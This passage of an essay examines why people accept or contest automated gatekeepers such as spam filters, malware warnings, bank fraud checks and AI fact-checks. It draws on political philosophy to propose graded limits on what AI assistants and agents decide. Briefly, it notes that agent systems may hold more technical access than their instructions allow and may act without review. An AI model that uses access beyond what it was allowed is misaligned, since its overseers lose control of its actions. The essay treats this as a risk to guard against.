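| Email user, spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Usually | Yes | Accepted |
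| Honest customer, blocked card payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Usually | No | No | Mostly tolerated |
| Scam victim, bank warning | Too late | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Usually | No | No | Often ignored |
| Campaign, spam filter | Partly | No | No | No | Disputed | Barely | No | No | Fought in court |
| Software maker, "malicious" label | Partly | No | No | No | Disputed | Barely | No | No | Fought in court |
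| Bank customer, closed account | Rarely | No | No | No | Disputed | Barely | No | No | Disputed |
| Believer in a claim, "false" label | Sometimes | Partly | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Disputed, but lowers belief |
| X user, Grok's fact-check | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | No | In demand, but not binding |
| Chatbot user, refusal on ethical grounds | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | No | Unknown | Barely | No | No | Strongly disliked |

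Many of the table's entries are judgments, and the last column combines different kinds of evidence, such as clicks, opinions and lawsuits. Even so, the table shows that people who share the gatekeeper's goal nearly always benefit from its verdicts too. These two explanations are confounded, meaning they occur together so often that we can't tell from the cases which one matters. Pairs of cases that differ in only a few respects are more informative.

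### Ordinary spam and campaign email

Shops lose email to Gmail's spam filter too, but it was a political party that sued.

The people who receive campaign email seem to like the filter. In 2022, Google asked the Federal Election Commission to approve a pilot program that would deliver registered campaigns' email to the inbox. *Leave campaign emails in spam, FEC commenters demand* (Axios, 2022) reports that the public sent hundreds of comments, virtually all negative. People who write to a regulator aren't typical, but their comments show that some users defend the filter when they are thinking about it, so unawareness can't be the only reason users accept it. Recipients who benefit from the filter's verdicts like them, even when the same verdicts hurt and anger campaigns.

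Campaigns also compare their treatment with a rival's. In the 2020 study by Iqbal and colleagues, Outlook sent a larger share of Republican email to spam than Gmail did. Yet the Republican committees filed their complaint about Gmail, where Democratic email fared far better than theirs. They seem to have objected more to the difference between the parties than to how much of their own email went to spam. Other differences between the two services could also explain their choice, including Google's reputation among Republicans and the number of voters who use Gmail.

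### "Malicious" and "potentially unwanted"

Malwarebytes applied both labels to the same products from one competitor, Enigma, so this pair has the fewest other differences. "Malicious" was the label that Enigma could sue over, because evidence could prove it wrong. If people accepted verdicts because they could check them, that label should have caused less trouble, but being able to check a verdict also gives the loser a way to fight it.

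However, the court was deciding what a company can sue over, not what customers accept. "Malicious" is also the more damaging accusation, and the line between the labels is not sharp. Malwarebytes' criteria for unwanted programs covered "obtrusive, misleading, or deceptive" advertising (Tushnet, 2019, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*). Evidence can show that an advertisement is deceptive, but whether it is obtrusive is largely a matter of taste.

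The companies' rivalry applied to both labels, so it can't explain why the court treated one label differently from the other. It may explain why the dispute became so bitter. Neither company had flagged the other's software in their first eight years as competitors, so the change in 2016 looked suspicious.

### Imposed labels and requested fact-checks

A fact-checker's label and a reply from Grok can contain the same judgment about the same post. Americans have fought over the labels for years, yet X users have asked chatbots for fact-checks more than a million times. People may be more willing to accept verdicts they asked for, but two other differences could also explain this. Meta showed labeled posts to fewer people, whereas Grok's reply doesn't affect a post's reach, and the people who ask Grok are self-selected.

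The closest test so far is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They randomly assigned participants to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, to have the option of revealing them with a click, or to see none. They then measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

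Discernment fell by 4.5 points when participants had to see the fact-checks and by 0.3 points when they could choose whether to see them. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that requesting a judgment matters, because the fact-checks were poor. DeVerna and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified only 3 of the 20 true headlines and was unsure about 13. Participants who chose to see a fact-check were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT correctly called false. That probably reflects which participants chose to see fact-checks and for which headlines. The experiment also measured only belief and willingness to share, so it can't show whether people grant more authority to a fact-checker they have consulted.

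Asking for a judgment may affect whether people resent it more than whether they believe it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants read about AI help that was either requested or unrequested, and found the unrequested help more threatening to their self-image. Whether the AI offered to help or went ahead without asking made no reliable difference. If this also applies to verdicts, a pop-up offering to check a post could annoy people nearly as much as a label added without asking.

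Verdicts can persuade people who didn't ask for them. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

### Ordinary customers and scam victims

A bank may show the same warning to a customer who is paying a builder and to one who is paying a criminal posing as a police officer. Both want to keep their money from thieves, would benefit from an accurate warning, and can usually go ahead with the payment. The main difference is that the criminal is also advising the scam victim.

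*The psychology of scams*, by the British consumer group Which?, describes interviews with 20 victims of bank transfer scams. The scammers had often coached them to ignore their bank's warnings. Many victims had doubts, and some questioned the scammer or tried to check the story, but they found the fraud very hard to detect once they believed it. People must therefore share the gatekeeper's goal and also think that it understands the situation better than they do, or better than whoever else is advising them. The browser data also support this, since Chrome users ignored malware warnings about twice as often on sites they already knew.

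Victims differ from other customers in further ways. Scammers create a sense of urgency, and many victims were already stressed, tired or upset.

Ordinary customers don't necessarily accept the warning either. Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey, commissioned by an anti-fraud company, in which only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Someone who clicks past the warning to pay a builder does the same thing as the victim, but the bank has no reason to notice because the payment was honest. Britain's payments regulator has suggested showing fewer warnings and saving them for risky payments, partly because people grow tired of them (Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*).

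### Why facts versus values is too simple

A simpler theory, that people let machines settle questions of fact but not of value, fits only some of the cases. People do trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective, but many of the fiercest disputes are about facts, such as whether a headline is false, who won the 2020 election or whether a payee is a criminal.

A question can have a correct answer that not everyone can find. In the February 2026 version of their study, Renault and colleagues looked at posts that both Grok and Perplexity had checked. For 13.6 percent of them, one chatbot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A user who saw both replies would have to decide which chatbot to trust.

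People also accept many rules that depend on values. A spam filter decides what is "unwanted", which is a judgment about what people should have to put up with. Participants in the ModerHate experiment rated the algorithm's removal of hate speech about as fair as a human's. Americans may agree more about such rules than they realize. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Solomon, Hall and colleagues whose title states that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know it.

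The theory also doesn't account for the action that follows a verdict. Appel and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about removing headlines that both considered false. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) reports similar disagreement about individual articles. Majorities in favor of removing an article were almost always slim, and only one exceeded 70 percent. People within a party disagreed too. More than a fifth of conservatives would have objected to the milder measures that most conservatives preferred, so giving each party its own rules would still leave many people dissatisfied.

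Experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the distinction between rule enforcement and moral judgment fits the cases somewhat better, but it can't explain why Americans rated automatic traffic tickets below neutral.

Two things predict disputes better than whether a verdict is about facts or values: whether the people affected want what the rule is for, and whether a mistake would help someone they distrust. Almost everyone wants to avoid malware, and few web users suspect a browser's maker of profiting from a false alarm. A wrong verdict on an election claim helps one party, so the other party's supporters have a reason to doubt it even though the question is factual.

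### Which explanations do the most work

Agreement with the outcome has the strongest measured effect on how people rate a decision. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, it explained 27 percent of the variation in legitimacy scores by itself. But that effect can't explain why people agree so widely about malware and so little about political posts.

A shared goal best explains the differences between cases. It fits people's acceptance of malware warnings, spam filters and fraud checks, and the anger of campaigns and software makers. Scam victims are the main exception. Benefiting from the verdict fits nearly as well, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these cases.

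The next explanation, the belief that errors fall mainly on one's own group, applies to fewer cases, but they include the most heated ones. Its weakness is that people who notice uneven results usually distrust the operator as well. Uneven results can also have an innocent cause, as with the sanctions on Twitter users. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook's removals around the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021 probably fell more heavily on right-leaning pages, but posts from pages known for misinformation also had a higher removal rate.

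Distrust of the operator seems to depend on who makes the decisions. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, a quarter of participants worried that paid contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16 percent worried that the platform could build its biases into an algorithm. Only 2 percent expressed a similar worry about expert panels or user juries.

The other four explanations do less:

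- **Not noticing** explains a lack of complaints better than it explains acceptance.
- **Overrides and appeals** exist in some of the best-received cases and some of the worst, and several experiments found that an appeal did not make an unwelcome decision seem fairer.
- **Asking for the verdict** probably removes one reason for resentment, but no study has separated it from the low stakes of a chatbot's reply.
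- **Being able to check the result** is the weakest explanation. People obey malware warnings without ever learning whether the site was dangerous. Checking mainly helps afterwards, when a customer wants a blocked payment to go through.

Accuracy isn't one of the eight, but they may not be enough without it. Certificate warnings served a goal that users shared, were for the users' benefit and could be overridden, yet Chrome users clicked through most of them in 2013, when false alarms were common.

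### Experiments that would separate them

Researchers could test several of these explanations at once in a news app:

1. Participants read 40 political headlines and mark the ones they would like checked.
2. The app shows verdicts on a random half of the marked headlines and a random half of the unmarked ones, and some of the verdicts are wrong at random.
3. For marked headlines, the app presents the verdict either as the answer to the participant's request or as a label that every reader sees. The wording of the verdict is the same.
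4. Participants also learn about the service's past errors, which either affected both parties equally or mostly affected their own. The total number of errors is the same.
5. Some participants read that a well-known company runs the service and others that an independent body does. Some can ask for a human review and others can't.

The third step would compare only headlines that participants wanted checked, so it would show whether the request itself matters. The fourth and fifth would separate the effect of uneven errors from the effect of distrust of the operator. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants whether they believed each headline and whether the service should have the authority to make such decisions. They would then reveal which verdicts were wrong.

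The answers about authority should come from people who rejected a verdict. With 3,200 participants, each comparison in the last two steps would have 1,600 people on each side. If a third of them rejected at least one verdict, about 530 would remain on each side.

Separating the effect of a shared goal from that of a personal benefit would take a different experiment, and payment fraud checks would suit it well. Every customer would face the same check, but some would be told that they bear any loss from fraud and others that the bank does. Both groups would presumably want to stop the thief. If customers tolerated the check less when only the bank's money was at risk, personal benefit would matter apart from the shared goal. Researchers should look especially at customers whose legitimate payments the check had stopped.

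## What assistants and agents should and should not decide

A shared goal best explains which verdicts people accept, but their acceptance doesn't show that a gatekeeper has the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly notes that many people may obey a state because they mistakenly think it has the right to rule.

People can grant a gatekeeper too much authority or too little. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the title phrase for automated systems whose power people have accepted automatically. Research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, reported in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), suggests that acceptance can be easy to win. Putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even when the policy was online censorship. Abiri also describes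 the opposite problem, in which many people asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for social media, though it had given people far more ways to speak and organize.

### Raz on following someone else's judgment

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to serve the people it directs. Its authority is normally justified if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The directives should be based on those same reasons, and people who accept them don't weigh the reasons again each time.

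Malware warnings do well on this test. Web users already have reason to keep thieves out of their computers, and Google scans far more pages than any of them could. A person who reconsidered the danger at every warning would probably do worse than one who always turned back.

The test can have different results for different people, and Raz doubted that any state has authority over all its citizens on every subject. A security researcher who needs a sample of the malware would do worse by obeying the warning, so the browser has no authority over her. An override lets her go ahead without the browser having to work out who she is.

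Raz also held that choosing for oneself sometimes matters more than choosing well. Government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but he should still pick his own. Voting seems similar. Even an assistant that could predict which candidate would best serve a voter's interests should leave the choice to the voter.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test grants authority too easily. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser can't demand obedience. Raz could reply that the adviser gives only conditional advice, since clients are free not to pursue money. As in Darwall's example, a chatbot's good record gives people a reason to believe its fact-checks, but it doesn't entitle the chatbot's operator to hide posts labeled false. The test also concerns only the person who follows the directive, so even if a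 spam filter serves its users very well, that can't by itself justify its power over senders.

### Danaher on algorithms that people can't follow

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the algorithms decide well and respect everyone's privacy. He accepts that good results make a decision process more legitimate, but he argues that people must also be able to take part and to understand how the decisions come about, and that relying more on algorithms leaves less room for both.

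Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He thinks knowing a system's general purpose is not enough when it has power over people. If a tax agency uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate, citizens must be able to examine and criticize the factors it uses, though they don't need every detail. By this standard, a mail provider that says only "we block spam" explains too little. Google's list of the signals behind Gmail's filter is better, because a sender can at least dispute whether spam reports are a fair signal.

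Danaher writes about public decisions backed by force, but most gatekeepers are private. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) extends similar demands to companies that govern people, and mentions removing posts and the prompts that ChatGPT refuses. He argues that such power needs a good purpose, a proper procedure and the right people in charge, and that any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether it meets these standards. Where each decision matters little to the individual, an explanation of the whole system can be enough. A public account of a spam filter's rules could meet this demand, but someone whom a company has reported to the police needs an explanation of that decision.

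Danaher does not want to abolish these systems, which can find patterns people miss and might be less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review will solve the problem. Reviewers may not understand the algorithm either, and if only a few experts do, everyone else must rely on them. He has similar doubts about giving each person an AI helper, because people might defer to it.

### Power that people who disagree can accept

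Another tradition in political philosophy starts from disagreement. Its central principle, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states it, is that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Some philosophers require everyone to share these reasons, while others allow them to differ, as when two people trade apples for bananas, each for their own private reasons.

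The principle concerns what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, not what they actually agree to, so a fraudster's dislike of fraud checks does not rule them out. For gatekeepers, it makes most sense to apply the principle to rules rather than single verdicts. If a browser wrongly blocks a shop owner's site, the owner can reject that verdict and still have good reason to support malware blocking, provided the browser's maker corrects mistakes quickly.

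People are much less willing to accept a rule that removes false political claims. In the survey by Appel and colleagues, many people who agreed that a headline was false still opposed removing it. An operator would need a further reason to justify removal to them, such as an imminent danger to someone. A label needs less justification because everyone can still read the post.

Critics object that in a diverse society somebody will have reason to reject almost any law. This objection is less serious for a gatekeeper than for a state, because the operator can often choose a milder action instead of giving up the rule.

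### Graded limits

These ideas support limits that become stricter as the gatekeeper's action becomes stronger. The limits are an argument rather than a research finding, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| What the assistant or agent does | Conditions | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks by default | The evidence is strong, the harm would be quick, and nearly everyone affected wants what the rule is for | The person sees the block and can override it |
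| Warns and shows the evidence | The evidence points to danger but leaves real doubt, or the person may know something the system doesn't | The warning gives the specific reason |
| States a finding and leaves the choice to the user | The evidence settles a factual claim, but people may still disagree about what to do | The answer gives sources and says how certain it is |
| Sets out the dispute | The question is contested, even among informed people | The answer corrects factual errors on every side |
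| Passes the matter to a human | A mistake would be serious and hard to undo, or the rule needs interpretation | The reviewer has the evidence, enough time and the power to refuse |

An override makes sense only when the person using it bears most of the risk. People may take risks with their own laptops, but someone who posts a threat should not be able to override its removal. The operator should offer that person an appeal instead, and the rule should come from the law or a published policy. Scam victims would use an override, so a short delay and a call from a trained person would suit them better.

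The difference between advice and action is especially important for agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can lose the chance to review a decision first when a system has permission to act directly, and that a system may have more technical access than its instructions allow. An agent that tidies an inbox should therefore move doubtful mail to a folder instead of deleting it, and keep a list of what it moved. It should also be technically unable to pay a new recipient or submit a police form until its user approves. Approval protects people only if they consider each request, and a user who has to approve fifty actions a day will soon click without reading, as many people did with certificate warnings.

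### How strong the evidence should be

The evidence a gatekeeper needs depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, H the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a harmless item. Stopping it does less damage on average than letting it through if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking an infected page prevents 90 units of harm. If users can override a mistaken block with one click, the mistake might do 10 units of harm, and blocking is worthwhile when p, the probability that the page is infected, is above 10 percent. If users can't override it, the mistake might do 60 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. An override therefore lets a gatekeeper act on weaker evidence. But a gatekeeper that often acts near the 10 percent threshold will mostly be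 wrong, so C, the harm from a mistaken block, has to include how much each false alarm weakens later warnings.

The formula works for malware because people roughly agree on the values of H and C. For a political post, someone who fears censorship will set C high, and someone who fears misinformation will set H high. If H is 20 and C is 80, an operator should remove the post only if it is more than 80 percent certain. If the values are reversed, the threshold falls to 20 percent. An operator that chooses between these thresholds has taken a side, even if its system estimates p perfectly. That is a strong reason to state the finding and leave the post up.

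### What EU law already requires

European law contains versions of some of these limits. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary, or the law authorizes it. Even then there must be safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. Closing someone's bank account could well fall under this rule, while a malware warning probably doesn't.

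The rule may change. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical summary by an Austrian labor organization, reports that the European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reported in March 2026 that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. Britain has already replaced the rule with its own version. A decision there counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. That wording is useful because it may cover decisions in which a clerk approves whatever the computer recommends.

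The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their moderation rules and explain how they use algorithms and human review. When a user complains about a decision, the platform must give reasons for the outcome, and must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was unjustified. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording may let staff oversee the system without examining every complaint. That would save a lot of work, but users would get much less than most people probably mean by "human review".

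The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and that platforms reversed 30 percent, or about 50 million. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate for all moderation is probably lower. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. Lazar's demand that the right people be in charge is hard to avoid when companies write the rules behind nearly all of these decisions.

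Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, usually for free. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the disputes where it could see the content.

These bodies can't force a platform to comply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from a German body called User Rights. The final treatment of the content matched its recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1 percent of cases that had a substantive legal review. The figure for all concluded cases, 84.4 percent, is inflated because platforms often failed to supply the content, and User Rights then nearly always ruled for the user. Eder and Russo work for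 User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in the system's growth. Even so, an appeal is worth little if the reviewer can't see the evidence or the operator can ignore the result.

### The example email

Under these limits, a mail assistant would treat the link and the text of the email about the discarded ballots separately. It would disable the link to the malware, say why, and let the user override the block. It would leave the text readable, including the accusation against officials.

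If the sender's domain were a week old and didn't belong to the legal fund, the assistant would warn the user and show those two facts. An agent with access to the user's bank account would ask before donating, since the money would be hard to recover.

The assistant would report what it could find about the ballots, such as the number the county rejected for missing signatures and any court or audit findings. It would point out that much of this evidence comes from the office accused in the email, and would say so if there were no independent evidence yet. The fairness of the signature rule is contested, so the assistant would set out the dispute if the user asked.

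The call to "confront" election staff needs interpretation. The assistant could tell the user that some readers might take it as a threat, but it should not report the sender to the police on its own. If someone reported the email to the mail provider, a human there should decide whether it broke a rule against threats.

### Four harder cases

A post tells supporters of one party to vote on Wednesday, although the election is on Tuesday. This justifies the strongest action of the four. The election office can confirm the date, a voter who misses the election can't vote later, and voters of every party have reason to want a rule against false voting dates. A platform could remove the post under a published policy, show the right date in its place and offer a fast appeal. It should check the date again before acting, because an emergency can postpone an election. An honest mistake harms voters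 as much as a lie, so the platform can correct the date without judging the motive. Whether to suspend the author depends on the motive, and a human should decide that.

Vaccine posts often combine several claims. If a post says that the measles vaccine causes autism, an assistant should say that large studies have found no link. If a post says that a particular vaccine has a rare side effect, the claim may be true even if the author wants to discourage vaccination. Whether schools should require vaccination depends partly on values, so the assistant should give the evidence on disease and side effects and describe the dispute over parents' choice. A parent asking about a child with a serious illness needs a doctor, because the general finding may not apply to that child.

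The main difficulty with a faked video of a candidate is often proving that it is fake. Detection software gives a probability, and a high score alone doesn't justify telling millions of voters that a video is fake. The original footage is much better evidence. If the platform has it, the label should say the video is fake and link to the original so viewers can compare the two. Without such evidence, the platform should say that it has not confirmed the video and pass it to human reviewers at once, since a verdict after the election comes too late. The candidate's denial isn't enough, because politicians also have reason to call genuine videos fake.

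If a user tells a chatbot to "just say true or false" and the evidence settles the claim, the chatbot should answer in its first word, then give its reason and a source. It should also say when it is unsure, because people often follow fact-checks that are wrong. If the question is contested rather than factual, such as whether the death penalty is right, the chatbot should give the best argument for each side, even if the user demands a yes or no. It shouldn't lecture the user for asking.

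### Objections

If a gatekeeper holds back whenever people disagree, anyone can limit it by manufacturing a dispute. A company that sells a dangerous product could pay for a few contrary studies and then call the danger contested. Public justification offers a partial answer, because a factual claim that the evidence has falsified doesn't count as a reason, however many people repeat it. An assistant should treat a factual question as contested only if people who know the evidence still disagree after considering each other's best arguments. In practice, the operator will decide who those people are. It should therefore publish its test and let outsiders challenge how it classifies a question, which would make abuse easier to detect even though the operator would keep its power.

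An answer that gives equal space to two unequal bodies of evidence can also mislead, because it makes the weaker one look stronger than it is. An assistant should therefore state what the evidence has settled before it describes a dispute. For example, it can say that vaccines do not cause autism and then present both views on whether vaccination should be compulsory.

A platform that leaves up a threat has made a decision that affects the person threatened. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63 percent of cases about content they had left up and 52 percent of cases about content they had removed. European users can challenge both kinds of decision, and users elsewhere should be able to do the same. But the two kinds of mistake are not always equally serious. People can still judge and answer a false political claim that stays up, but not one that has been removed. When the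 evidence on such a claim is uncertain, the operator should choose a milder action than removal rather than do nothing.

A more troubling objection is that people may accept too much, because this would weaken the safeguards too. An override doesn't help people who never question a verdict, and a reviewer who approves everything adds only delay. Danaher borrows the writer Evgeny Morozov's phrase "invisible barbed wire" for systems that seem to help people while narrowing what they can understand and choose. Operators could test whether reviewers approve too much by adding deliberate errors to their caseload and publishing how many they catch. They could also send users a monthly sample of what a filter has hidden. Above all, an operator should not treat a lack of complaints as permission to give its system more power.

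Finally, countries differ in their laws, their institutions and how much their people trust those institutions. Abiri argues that no single global design can win recognition everywhere, and that each country should place the rules for AI in institutions its people already see as authoritative. That is a good reason for countries to choose different bodies to write the rules and hear appeals, but not for an assistant to change its answer about who won an election when a user crosses a border. If a government orders an operator to block a true statement, the operator should tell users that the law required the block, wherever it can legally do so, and should never label the statement false.
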